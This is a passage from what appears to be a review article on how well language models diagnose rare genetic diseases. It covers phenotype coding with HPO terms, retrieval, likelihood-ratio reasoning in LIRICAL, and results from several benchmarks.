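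Curators have never used 40.4% of HPO terms to describe a disease, and the models coded only 0.3% of those correctly. From these figures, GPT-4o's accuracy on the remaining terms works out at about 15%. The length of a term's name and its depth in the hierarchy had little effect on accuracy.

Models give a wrong code instead of none partly because the format is easy to imitate. Every HPO code consists of "HP:" and seven digits, so a model trained to continue text can always produce something that looks like one. The prompt also allowed only a code as the answer, which ruled out "I don't know". Software can reject codes that don't exist, but a wrong code that belongs to another term is more dangerous because it passes that check. Night blindness is HP:0000662, and HP:0000664 means eyebrows that meet in the middle, so one wrong digit gives Mira a facial feature she doesn't have.

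For the same reason, Chimirri and colleagues asked their models to name diseases and used a program to find the Mondo codes. A poor score on codes is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the patient.

### Choosing a term from a list

Retrieval largely solves the problem of invented codes because the model can copy the code from a retrieved entry. *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* introduced RAG-HPO, in which a language model first extracts the abnormal findings from the text. A similarity search then compares each finding with 54,000 phrases that already have HPO codes, and the model chooses from the 20 closest. On 20 published case reports, RAG-HPO with Llama 3 70B had better precision and recall than the same Llama model alone.

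The gains from retrieval vary. In RareBench, showing GPT-4 the 20 nearest HPO terms for each of its answers raised its F1 from 24.5% to 32.2%, still a low score. In RARE-PHENIX, using retrieval to convert phrases to HPO terms raised precision from 25% to 43% and left recall almost unchanged, so the main benefit was fewer incorrect terms.

Even when the model is given the code, it still has to choose the right term, and the most similar term can be medically wrong. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* compares the top search match with the term GPT-3.5 chose when shown several candidates.

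| Phrase | Closest term by similarity | GPT-3.5's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral foot drop | Bilateral clubfoot (0.94) | Foot drop (0.93) |
| Absent ankle jerks | Absent knee jerk reflex (0.96) | Absent ankle reflexes (0.95) |
| Pale fundi | Pale eyelashes (0.92) | Depigmented fundus (0.91) |

The numbers are similarity scores, and in each row the wrong term scores 0.01 higher than the right one. Foot drop is a weakness that stops the patient from lifting the front of the foot, often because of nerve damage, while clubfoot is a deformity present from birth. Confusing them would point a diagnostic tool towards the wrong group of diseases. The fundus is the back of the eye and is unrelated to the eyelashes. Even an older model like GPT-3.5 could tell these terms apart when given the options.

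*OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with current models, on 13,390 phrases from seven collections. Its program searches for candidate terms similar to the phrase, and GPT-5.6 Sol compares the phrase with each candidate's name, synonyms and definition. If the search and the model choose different but closely related HPO terms, the program asks the model again and tells it how the terms are related. The program chose the right term for 86.75% of the phrases, compared with 81.68% for the best version of RAG-HPO.

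Similarity search alone reached 80.82%, so the language model accounts for only part of the accuracy. The choice of model made little difference. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.62%, GPT-5.6 Sol 87.67% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 87.52%. Accuracy depended much more on the wording of the phrase than on the model.

| Words the phrase shares with the HPO term or its synonyms | Share of phrases with the right term |
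|---|---|
| Exact match | 99.92% |
| High overlap | 84.06% |
| Low overlap | 74.58% |
| No overlap | 58.13% |

The average is high because many phrases already contain the words of the HPO term, and matching those takes no medical understanding. "Bumps into furniture at dusk" shares no words with "night blindness", and the best program got about four in ten such phrases wrong. Phrases of four or more words were also harder, with 73.16% correct. Song and colleagues tested phrases already extracted from the text. A model reading a whole note might do better because the surrounding sentences can show what a phrase means, but it would have to find the phrase first.

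Terms can also be right but too general. When a patient's blood homocysteine was "persistently elevated", the model first chose "Abnormal circulating homocysteine concentration" over the more specific "Hyperhomocystinemia". The general term covers both high and low levels, so a diagnostic tool can't use it to separate diseases that raise homocysteine from those that lower it. The extra check on family relations corrected this case but raised overall accuracy by only 0.10 points. RARE-PHENIX made similar errors, and many of its surplus terms were parents of the ones the specialists had chosen. Doctors also have trouble choosing the right terms, which *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* attributes to the HPO's size and layered structure.

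### Disease names, synonyms and subtypes

A disease can have several names. Neurofibromatosis type 1, for example, is also called NF1 and von Recklinghausen's disease. A program that treats these as three diseases will mark correct answers wrong. Current software handles synonyms well. Song and colleagues' program matched 97.66% of 256 disease names to the right Mondo entry, and it scored 92.19% on 960 disease names from a different collection and catalogue.

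Subtypes are harder because whether an answer is right depends on what the diagnosis is for. Developmental and epileptic encephalopathies are severe epilepsies of early childhood that also impair development, and OMIM lists around a hundred numbered types by gene. If a patient has type 4 and a model gives only the family name, the answer lacks the number but is still enough for a doctor who needs to order a test, because exome sequencing or a broad epilepsy gene panel can look for the common subtypes at once. Chimirri and colleagues' scoring program also did not distinguish between subtypes, and accepted Loeys-Dietz syndrome, which weakens the arteries, for any of its six genetic forms.

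The type number can matter once treatment starts. Carbamazepine and similar epilepsy drugs, which block sodium channels in nerve cells, often make seizures worse in type 6A, better known as Dravet syndrome, which is caused by variants in the gene SCN1A. The same drugs often help in type 7, which is caused by variants in KCNQ2. Relatives who want to find out whether they carry a variant also need to know the exact gene.

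Lenient scoring can hide differences between models. Dravet syndrome usually begins in the first year of life with long seizures during a fever, and a good model should recognise that pattern. If naming only the disease family earns full credit, a model that recognises Dravet syndrome scores no better than one that doesn't. A fair rule would require the subtype only when the findings given to the model are enough to identify it.

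### What coding leaves out

A model may do badly on coded findings because it misinterprets them or because the codes omit information it needs. To compare the two kinds of input, Chen and colleagues gave their model, RaDaR, either the full hospital record or only the phenotypes for the same patients. The table shows how often the right disease was among its first five answers.

| Hospital | Patients | Full record | Phenotypes only |
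|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% |
| Xijing Hospital | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% |

The model was the same in both columns, so its medical knowledge can't explain the drop. After reviewing individual cases, the RaDaR team attributed a similar gap between RaDaR and DeepRare, which works from phenotypes, to inaccurate extraction and the loss of key information. The team had extracted the findings for its phenotype-driven tools automatically with PhenoTagger, and RaDaR's phenotype-only input probably came from the same step. RaDaR was also trained mostly on written case descriptions, so a bare list of findings was an unfamiliar kind of input.

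Even perfect coding into HPO terms loses some information. One patient had lived with a fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit, and a test on the affected tissue later supported this diagnosis. The variant that causes this disease is often present only in the overgrown tissue, so a negative blood test is consistent with it. A list of HPO terms can record the overgrowth but not the negative test.

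On the 75 RareBench patients whom doctors also diagnosed, GPT-4 ranked the right disease first for 52.0% when given a list of phenotypes and 45.3% when given the patient's record. Chen and colleagues explain that the list summarises the important findings and drops irrelevant detail. The difference is five patients, which could be chance. The quality of the list may also matter more than the format. A list that keeps the important findings can help a model, but a faulty automatic one gives it less useful information than the original notes.

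GPT-4's results in RareBench also show that a model can use a finding without producing the exact term for it, so coding is not the same as understanding. GPT-4 wrote HPO terms poorly, with an F1 of 24.5%, yet from the text of records at the same hospital it named the right disease first for nearly half of the 75 patients.

### Ten languages

If wording were the problem, models should do worse in languages with less medical text. Chimirri and colleagues tested models in ten languages on 4,917 patients, covering 360 genetic diseases. They inserted expert translations of the HPO terms, an average of 14 per patient, into a fixed template in each language and asked for the diagnosis in English.

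GPT-4o's accuracy varied little across the ten languages, and English ranked third for the first answer. It did worst in Japanese, where it gave no usable diagnosis for 247 patients, compared with one in English. Counting those 247 as wrong lowers its Japanese score from 16.9% to 16.1%. Meditron3-70B, the medical model, ranked the right disease first slightly more often in Japanese (16.9%) than in English (15.4%). The right disease was among its first ten answers least often in English (23.2%) and most often in Dutch (28.0%). The differences between languages were statistically significant but small. Failures to match answers to the correct disease may explain some of them, because Meditron3 sometimes ignored the request to answer in English.

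The models therefore seem to link a finding to a disease through something more general than the English words for the finding, at least when it is described in standard medical terms.

The study didn't test how models handle a patient's own words. The models received every finding as a correct medical term, so they never had to work out which term fits a description such as "bumping into furniture". Chimirri and colleagues acknowledge that lists of terms may miss difficulties that real notes in each language would raise. Song and colleagues' results on phrases with no shared words suggest that these difficulties are considerable.

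The same design also limits how much weak concept understanding can explain. Experts had already identified the findings, separated those present from those absent and chosen the terms, so errors in those steps can't account for the models' misses. GPT-4o still left the right disease off its list for 3,384 of the 4,917 patients in English. That count includes a small number of answers whose disease names the scoring program could not match.

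## Limited clinical reasoning: ranking diseases from incomplete evidence

Doctors rarely have all the evidence when they list possible diseases. They must judge how strongly each finding points to each disease, and how far to favour common illnesses over rare ones. A language model has the same task. Poor weighing of the evidence could explain many of the diagnoses that GPT-4o missed when given correctly coded findings. Missing knowledge could also explain them, and only a few experiments separate these two causes.

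### Odds and likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one disease over another. It is the probability of the finding in patients with one disease divided by its probability in patients with the other. If a rash occurs in 50% of patients with disease A and 5% of patients with disease B, it favours A by a ratio of 10.

To combine several findings, a doctor can start with the prior odds, which compare how common the two diseases are among similar patients, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each finding:

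odds after the findings = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose that one child has Bardet-Biedl syndrome for every 1,000 who have ordinary obesity and an unrelated eye problem, and that each of Mira's findings is ten times as common in children with the syndrome as in the others. These figures are invented, and the real prior odds of the syndrome would be much lower.

| Evidence so far | Odds, syndrome against ordinary illness | Probability of the syndrome |
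|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1,000 | 0.1% |
| Obesity since she was a toddler | 1:100 | 1% |
| Night blindness | 1:10 | 9% |
| Extra finger at birth | 1:1 | 50% |
| Kidney cysts | 10:1 | 91% |

Mira's family doctor knew only about her weight and her eyesight. Ordinary illness was still ten times more likely than the syndrome, so it made sense to advise her on diet and send her to an optician. The third finding only makes the two explanations equally likely, and the fourth makes the syndrome more likely. A doctor who never hears about the finger would still have odds of 1:1 after the kidney scan.

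A good diagnostician's judgement comes close to this arithmetic, though few doctors do it on paper. The arithmetic also reveals a problem with the usual tests of language models. After two findings, a model that answers "ordinary obesity" will be right for ten out of eleven such children, but a benchmark of only rare-disease patients would mark it wrong. Recall@1 can therefore penalise sound reasoning from early evidence. Chimirri and colleagues reduced this problem by telling GPT-4o that the disease was genetic, which rules out most common illnesses.

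Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, having one finding doesn't make another more likely. Often they aren't independent. Night blindness and a narrowing field of vision can both come from the same damage to the retina, so a child with one will often have the other. If each finding alone raises the odds tenfold, multiplying the ratios would raise them 100-fold, when the two together may justify little more than a tenfold increase. Treating overlapping findings as separate evidence therefore leads to overconfidence in the diagnosis.

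### How LIRICAL does the calculation

LIRICAL, one of the phenotype-driven tools, carries out this calculation for every disease in its database (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*). For each of the patient's HPO terms, it looks up how often patients with the disease have that finding. In neurofibromatosis type 1, for example, curators recorded seizures in 19 of 437 patients and multiple café-au-lait spots (flat brown patches on the skin) in 338 of 442. LIRICAL then divides this frequency by the average frequency across all the other diseases to get the ratio. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients with one disease, in half the patients with each of 13 others, and in none of the remaining diseases. With 7,622 other diseases, the average is 13 × 0.5 / 7,622 = 0.00085, and the ratio is about 940.

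LIRICAL multiplies the ratios for all the findings, and so relies on the independence assumption. It converts the product into a probability with

probability = p × LR / (1 − p + p × LR),

where p is the probability of the disease before the findings and LR is the combined ratio. The original version gave every disease the same starting probability, 1/N for N diseases. With 8,297 diseases, each starts at 0.012%, and a disease needs a combined ratio of about 8,300 to reach 50%.

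Robinson and colleagues illustrate LIRICAL with a patient who has ataxia-pancytopenia syndrome, which affects coordination and the blood. They entered five characteristic findings, an unrelated one (severe short-sightedness) and a variant in the causal gene. One finding, a tendency to misjudge the distance of movements, favoured the syndrome about 71-fold. The combined likelihood ratio was about 4.4 million, giving a probability of 99.8%. The runner-up, a different inherited ataxia, matched four of the five findings but had a combined ratio of only about 250, giving 3.2%. The probabilities total more than 100% because LIRICAL compares each disease separately with all the rest.

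The variant supplied much of the evidence in that example. On 384 published cases, LIRICAL ranked the right gene in its first three answers for 92.9% of patients when it had genetic data. From phenotypes alone, it ranked the right disease in the first three for 43.7%, even though it calculates explicitly with curated frequencies. This suggests that many phenotype lists don't contain enough evidence to identify the disease, so a language model may miss such a case without having reasoned badly.

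LIRICAL also addresses a narrower problem than a family doctor does, because it assumes that the patient has some genetic disease and estimates which one. In an example from its documentation, obesity has a likelihood ratio of about 63 because few genetic diseases cause it. The ratio would be far smaller among children in general. If one child in ten is obese, the ratio for any disease can be at most about 10, even if every patient with that disease is obese.

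Doctors can correct the equal starting probabilities if they already suspect a group of diseases. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, added a setting to LIRICAL that raises the starting probability of a chosen group. A specialist who suspects a ciliopathy in Mira could raise all the ciliopathies, or only the 22 forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome. They tested the setting on 787 published cases, always raising a group that contained the right disease. The right disease moved up the list at every setting they tried, slightly more for narrow groups than for broad ones. They warn that raising the wrong group can push the right disease down the list.

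### The same knowledge with different reasoning

Groza and colleagues used LIRICAL to test the knowledge and reasoning of six models separately. They had already asked the models for the features of each disease in Orphanet. For each model, they replaced LIRICAL's curated profiles with the model's own and ran the program on more than 8,000 phenopackets covering 514 conditions. If the models failed at diagnosis only because they knew too little about the diseases, LIRICAL should also have failed with their profiles.

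LIRICAL did fairly well with the models' profiles. Its recall was lower with all of them than with the HPO team's, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's it matched its recall with Orphanet's curated profiles, and with GPT-4o's it came close. When the models ranked diseases themselves from the same patients' findings, their Recall@10 rarely exceeded 10%.

The models' knowledge could improve the curated profiles. Adding features that both GPT-4o and Claude had proposed raised recall by about 0.5% with the HPO team's profiles and by more with Orphanet's.

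This is good evidence that the models knew more about the diseases than they used in diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that they weighed the findings badly, because LIRICAL had other advantages. It checked the findings against every disease in its table, whereas a model asked for a diagnosis has to come up with the disease's name from the findings. The models were given the names when they wrote the profiles. They may therefore have failed to recall the right disease during diagnosis, and a list of candidates might fix that without any better weighing of evidence.

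The low direct scores also exaggerate the gap, since GPT-4o reached 31.2% with Chimirri and colleagues' fuller prompt and different scoring. Matching disease names introduced further errors for the models, while LIRICAL returned codes that a computer could check. The phenopackets also suit LIRICAL because curators had written them in the vocabulary it uses. The substitution test shows that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to poor reasoning.

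### A second test with four newer models

In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) also used language models to write disease profiles and a separate program to match patients to them. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI o3 each wrote profiles of 1,320 rare diseases. The program, GEN-KnowRD, compares a patient's description with the profiles and selects the 20 closest diseases. Qwen3-reranker-8B, a small language model, then reads the description alongside each of these 20 profiles and scores how well they match.

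The researchers compared a version of GEN-KnowRD that drew on all four sets of profiles with GPT-5 asked directly for a diagnosis. For 674 patients whose records consisted of HPO terms written out as text, GEN-KnowRD ranked the right disease first more than twice as often as GPT-5. But for 6,364 patients from published case reports, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first slightly more often.

The result for the coded records agrees with Groza and colleagues' finding, but the comparison is less controlled. GPT-5 did not write any of the profiles, so the experiment doesn't show that a single model failed to use knowledge it had. Three of the four models that wrote profiles could search the web, so some of the knowledge came from outside the models. Yan and colleagues had also trained part of the matching program on hospital notes, and the program could choose only among the diseases in the 1,320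 profiles, all of which were rare.

GEN-KnowRD's second stage is more informative about reasoning. With profiles from expert-written reports by the National Organization for Rare Disorders, the matching stage ranked the right disease first for 61.3% of patients, and rescoring by the small language model raised this to 83.7%. Rescoring with only the disease names worked less well. The 8-billion-parameter model could evidently compare a patient with a disease when it had descriptions of both and judged one pair at a time. The absolute scores are too high to trust, because some case reports described patients who already had a diagnosis, and the researchers left the text unchanged. But the improvement from rescoring suggests that the main difficulty may be getting the right disease onto a short list.

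### Too many findings

Case reports and phenopackets contain mostly relevant findings, while hospital notes also include many irrelevant ones. *MIMIC-RD* used a language-model program to search the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, for mentions of rare diseases. The program flagged 223 patients, and medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. The program also extracted phenotypes from these patients' discharge summaries, an average of about 128 per patient, compared with 16 in Reese and colleagues' phenopackets.

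The researchers gave the phenotype lists to five open models and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Some patients had more than one rare disease, so the researchers scored the models on all 192 recorded diseases.

| Model | Correct disease first | In the first five | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
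| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Almost every patient had at least one phenotype that Orphanet lists for their disease, whether or not the models identified the disease. The researchers conclude that the relevant findings were usually available and that most misses came from poor ranking.

One matching phenotype is very weak evidence, though. By the researchers' count, a single phenotype can belong to anywhere from 1 to more than 1,026 diseases in Orphanet. A finding that fits 1,000 diseases hardly helps to choose between them, and a list of 128 findings will match many diseases by chance. The patients whom the models diagnosed correctly shared many more phenotypes with the disease's profile than the others did. The other patients may have had less evidence in their notes. Some may also have come to hospital with a different illness,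 which most of the 128 findings would then describe.

The long lists do make the task a harder test of reasoning. In the odds calculation, an irrelevant finding has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the result, so a doctor can skip it. A model has to work out which of the 128 findings to skip. Overlapping findings add to the difficulty, because several entries may describe one problem. *CAVaLRi*, which extends LIRICAL's method to large sets of phenotypes, partly addresses this by learning from data how much weight to give the phenotypes relative to the genetic evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how much a language model's accuracy falls when irrelevant findings are added to the same patient's list, which would directly test its ability to ignore them.

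### Diseases that look alike

Recall@10 can hide poor judgement between similar diseases, because a model gets full credit for ranking the right disease anywhere in the top ten, even below several related diseases. *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to expose this weakness. Each case comes with a fixed list of candidate diseases, a median of 69, which includes the right one and usually about five look-alikes that share findings, a disease family or a gene with the right disease.

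The program or model only has to rank a fixed list of candidates. It does not have to recall the disease's name, which was the main uncertainty in Groza and colleagues' experiment. Each case has two to four findings, and Guo and colleagues replaced nearly all of them with the next more general HPO term, so the evidence is sparse and vague, as it often is early in an illness.

| Program | Correct disease first | In the first ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
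|---|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL | 35.9% | 79.3% | 0.50 |
| Exomiser | 16.0% | 68.4% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.0% | 57.0% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a summary of the evidence for each candidate | 7.2% | 54.9% | 0.22 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from 2026, had the right disease in its first ten answers for 135 of the 237 test cases (57.0%). In 59 of those 135 cases (43.7%), it ranked at least one look-alike above the right disease. On average, it ranked the right disease above about 69% of its look-alikes, compared with about 50% for guessing.

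When Guo and colleagues added a short summary of the evidence for every candidate, the model did no better overall, and the small drop in the table is within chance. The summaries did help it rank look-alikes below the right disease, which it did for 77% of them, up from 69%. In a further test, the model ranked only the right disease and its look-alikes, and could look up evidence first. It retrieved evidence on the right disease in 93.7% of cases but ranked that disease first in 54.0%, so missing information can't explain most of the errors.

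LIRICAL's lead is less convincing than it looks because Guo and colleagues derived the cases from curated disease profiles like the ones LIRICAL uses. A simple program that compares HPO terms probably benefited from this too, and it ranked the right disease above 89% of the look-alikes. Real patients also have findings that no profile lists. The comparison is still useful because the model did far worse than a simple calculation using the same few findings.

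Look-alike diseases were also the main source of error in GEN-KnowRD. Yan and colleagues examined 502 patients for whom it had ranked the right disease second, and used three language models to classify how the top two diseases were related. In 26.7% of cases, one disease was a broader or narrower version of the other, which is often harmless. In 25.1%, doctors commonly confuse the two diseases, and in another 17.7% they belonged to the same family. Only 11.6% of the pairs were unrelated.

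### Early and late evidence

RareArena's two tasks measure how much of the difficulty comes from incomplete evidence. In the screening task, the case description stops at an early stage, while the confirmation task includes the decisive test results but not the diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on 12,938 cases covering 3,727 diseases, its Recall@5 was 28 points higher in the confirmation task than in the screening task.

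The model and its knowledge were the same in both tasks, so the difference comes from the evidence. A single decisive test result can have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands, enough to outweigh a low starting probability. RaDaR still missed about 30% of cases in the confirmation task, even though the text contained the evidence doctors had used to reach the diagnosis. Either the model didn't know the disease well enough or it failed to use that evidence.

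Among the 113 patients whose notes RaDaR read visit by visit, each new scan or procedure in the record raised by 15% the odds that a wrong answer would become right. New symptoms, laboratory results and treatments had no significant effect. The effect of scans and procedures was only just significant, and the sample was small, but the result fits the idea that early wrong answers often occur because the right test has not been done yet.

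### Choosing the next question

A doctor with incomplete evidence can gather more. Most benchmarks give the model a finished record. Chen and colleagues, who built RareLens, criticise earlier tests for supplying complete patient information. Mira's diagnosis depended on a question about her birth, which a model that reads only the first doctor's notes cannot ask.

A good question is one whose answer would change the odds. Asking Mira about tiredness would help little, because tiredness occurs in so many diseases. An extra finger is common in Bardet-Biedl syndrome and very rare elsewhere, so asking about one would help much more.

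*HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a program. It starts with three of a patient's findings and ranks all the diseases in its catalogue by how often patients with each one have these findings. It then asks about HPO terms that are frequent in the leading candidates but uncommon across the catalogue. If the answer is yes, it moves on to more specific versions of the term, and if the answer is no, it drops that whole branch of the HPO. After at most 20 questions, a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, produces the final ranking from the findings and retrieved evidence.

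The table compares HPOQuest with the better of two systems that used the same language model and the same three findings but asked no questions. The patients come from four collections in RareBench.

| Collection | Patients | Recall@1, no questions | Recall@1, HPOQuest | Recall@5, no questions | Recall@5, HPOQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 5.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 18.2% | 15.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
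| LIRICAL cases | 370 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 39.5% | 45.1% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 33.2% | 27.6% | 52.6% | 49.0% |

The large gain in MME is 12 more patients out of 40. In the other collections, the questions helped a little or did some harm. For nine patients, the three starting findings already placed the right disease among the 15 closest profiles, and seven of the 12 came from this group. Questions seem to work best when the first findings point to roughly the right area, because the program builds its questions around the diseases already ranked highest. Mira's family doctor started with common findings, which would lead such a program to the wrong diseases.

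The test was also easier than a clinic in some ways. Two of the three starting findings were the patient's rarest ones, whereas patients often mention common complaints first. The program looked up each answer in the patient's record and treated any missing finding as a "no", although a doctor may never have checked for it. A "no" also didn't lower any disease's score in the running ranking, so Mira's normal hearing would not have counted against Alström syndrome until the final step.

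Zaripova and colleagues also let the language model choose the questions from the same list of allowed terms. Recall@1 was higher than with the program's formula in two collections and lower in the other two. This suggests that the model was about as good as the formula at choosing what to ask.

### Rare candidates and common ones

A diagnostician also has to decide how many rare diseases to consider when most patients have common illnesses. Rare diseases may go untested if a model leaves them out, but suggesting them too often causes false alarms. RareScale, the system in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Schumacher, Naik and Kannan, 2025), splits the job between two models. A small model trained on rare diseases proposes up to five candidates from a conversation between doctor and patient. GPT-4o lists five diagnoses of its own before seeing those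 candidates, then chooses the final five from both lists.

The researchers tested the system on simulated conversations about 575 rare diseases. An older expert system, a program with rules written by doctors, generated the patients' symptoms, and a language model turned them into dialogue. On 3,403 conversations written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o's five diagnoses included the right disease in 56.8% of cases when it worked alone and in 74.4% with the small model's candidates. The share of cases where its first diagnosis was correct rose less, from 28.7% to 33.1%. The researchers don't see this smaller gain as a fault, because a common illness should often come first at this stage.

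When the researchers had GPT-4o draw up the list of rare candidates itself, its score fell from 56.8% to 52.7%. Telling it to consider rare diseases was therefore not enough; it needed a source that connected the symptoms to the right names. This suggests missing knowledge or failed recall more than an excessive preference for common illnesses.

The final choice between candidates also caused errors. The small model's list of five contained the right disease in 88.8% of these conversations, so GPT-4o must have dropped it from its final list in at least 14% of them. These omissions were all mistakes because every patient in the test had a rare disease, but many of the same decisions would be right in general practice. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o balanced rare and common diseases well. The small model also had the advantage of training on conversations from the same expert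 system as the test.

The RareLens data now make a better test possible. Of the 157,525 cases, 114,689 are patients without a rare disease, whom Chen and colleagues included to measure false positives. To test how well a model balances rare and common diagnoses, researchers would have it give a full differential diagnosis for patients in both groups, then check the common diagnoses as well as the rare ones.

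### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

Groza and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked them for a diagnosis directly. Since then, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. If the older models' main problem was failing to use what they knew, these newer models should do much better. Some results point that way, such as gpt-oss's lead over the phenotype-driven tools in Recall@5 on RareBench and GPT-5's narrow lead over GEN-KnowRD on case reports.

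The newer models do less well when given only a short list of findings. GPT-5 was less accurate than PhenoBrain, an older phenotype-driven tool, on Yan and colleagues' coded records, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash trailed LIRICAL and Exomiser on the sparse findings in GraphRareBench. Some of the newer models' advantage on case reports may come from richer text and data leakage rather than from better weighing of evidence.

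The most direct measurement of the effect of reasoning comes from Jiang and colleagues' test, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.9 points from its reasoning mode. Differences in knowledge can't explain the gain, because the test compared the same model with and without written reasoning. But the model had the same training in both modes, and that training may have taught it better habits of diagnosis that don't depend on writing out its reasoning.

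RaDaR's training also makes it hard to credit its results to reasoning alone. The team trained it on chains of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for rare-disease cases. RaDaR then beat DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times as large, by 7 points in the RareArena screening task. Since the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, the improvement probably comes mostly from practice on tens of thousands of rare-disease cases. RaDaR's lead over the next best model was also largest for ultra-rare diseases, where such practice should matter most. It led by 6.9 points there and by 1.1 points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000.

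No published study appears to have repeated the LIRICAL substitution with a reasoning model. A repeat would use one current model to produce both the disease profiles and the diagnoses, with a good prompt and the same scoring for both. A third condition that also gave the model the list of candidate diseases would show whether its remaining errors come from failing to think of the disease or from ranking it too low.

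## What retrieval, tools and specialist training change

Helping a model with one of the three weaknesses can show whether that weakness was limiting it. If a model identifies more rare diseases when a program gives it descriptions of them, it probably lacked knowledge. If a written diagnostic procedure helps, it was probably reasoning badly. In the meta-analysis by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, systems with some form of help clearly outscored models working alone, but it's unclear from the pooled averages which weakness the help addressed, because the help took many forms and the patients differed. The more informative experiments test one model on the same patients with and without a single addition. Few such experiments exist, and the addition often contains more than the part that was supposed to be missing.

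### Retrieval

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any gain comes from the texts that the search adds to the prompt.

In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (2025), Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested the models on the 121 diseases in the first version of China's rare-disease catalogue. They took each disease's typical symptoms from a national registry, removed the names of subtypes and variants, and asked for one main diagnosis and five alternatives. An answer counted as correct if any of the six was the disease, a synonym or a broader category.

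| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Summaries of typical symptoms are much easier to diagnose than real patients, which helps to explain the high scores. When the researchers then added retrieval to Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest model in English, its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 79.3%, or 38 more diseases identified correctly.

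This result is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it looks, because the stored texts were ChatGPT-4o's own answers to the same 121 descriptions, mistakes included. For each question the search fetched the single closest answer, so the small model mostly just had to copy. It gave the same main diagnosis as the stored answer in 104 of the 121 cases, and it failed every time the stored answer was wrong. It also got glycogen storage disease wrong with the correct answer in the prompt, although it had identified that disease without retrieval. The design suits Zhong and colleagues' aim of testing how precisely the search worked. But it can't show whether a small model would do better with a textbook description of each disease, which is what a hospital could actually supply.

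The same study also tested DeepSeek-R1 7B, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on examples from a much larger model to write out its reasoning. It found 12 of the 121 diseases, compared with 58 for the ordinary Qwen. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this training destroyed medical knowledge, though they did not test the idea. The problem may be specific to very small models, since two of the better specialist models, RaDaR and RareSeek-R1, are based on larger members of the same DeepSeek family.

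### Selecting concepts before the search

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the three weaknesses, built a system that tries to address all of them. Before searching, it matches the terms in a question to medical concepts by standard code, by the parts of compound terms, by abbreviation or meaning, and across languages. Two terms with the same Orphanet or OMIM code get the top score of 1.0, and two with the same standard name get 0.8.

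The system then activates a limited number of concepts, with more for complicated questions. It lowers the score of any concept it has already used, so that the search doesn't keep returning to one idea. When nothing matches, it works through five fallbacks, starting with other diseases in the same family and ending with basic facts about rare diseases. It uses the chosen concepts to search the web and a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The graph has a layer for disease classification and genes, one for clinical features and treatment, and one for example cases.

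Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 100 question-and-answer pairs about rare diseases.

| Model | Accuracy alone | With a knowledge graph and simple matching | With the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The weaker model gained 15 points from the ordinary knowledge graph and another 7 from everything else, including the concept matching. QwQ-32B gained one point from each. Missing knowledge seems to explain these results better than weak concept understanding does, because most of the improvement came from the facts in the graph, and QwQ-32B, which already did well, benefited little from them.

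However, the questions came from BioASQ, a set that biomedical experts wrote about the research literature, so the test includes no patients to diagnose. A model can answer a question about Bardet-Biedl syndrome and still fail to suggest it for a girl who bumps into furniture at dusk. The paper also compares its best score with a threshold of 0.90 for clinical use, but gives no source for that threshold. Twelve rare-disease experts also rated the answers. QwQ's rating for understanding and reasoning rose from 3.7 to 4.4 out of 5, while its accuracy rose by only two points, so the extra material seems to have improved its explanations more than its conclusions.

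### DeepRare and its solved cases

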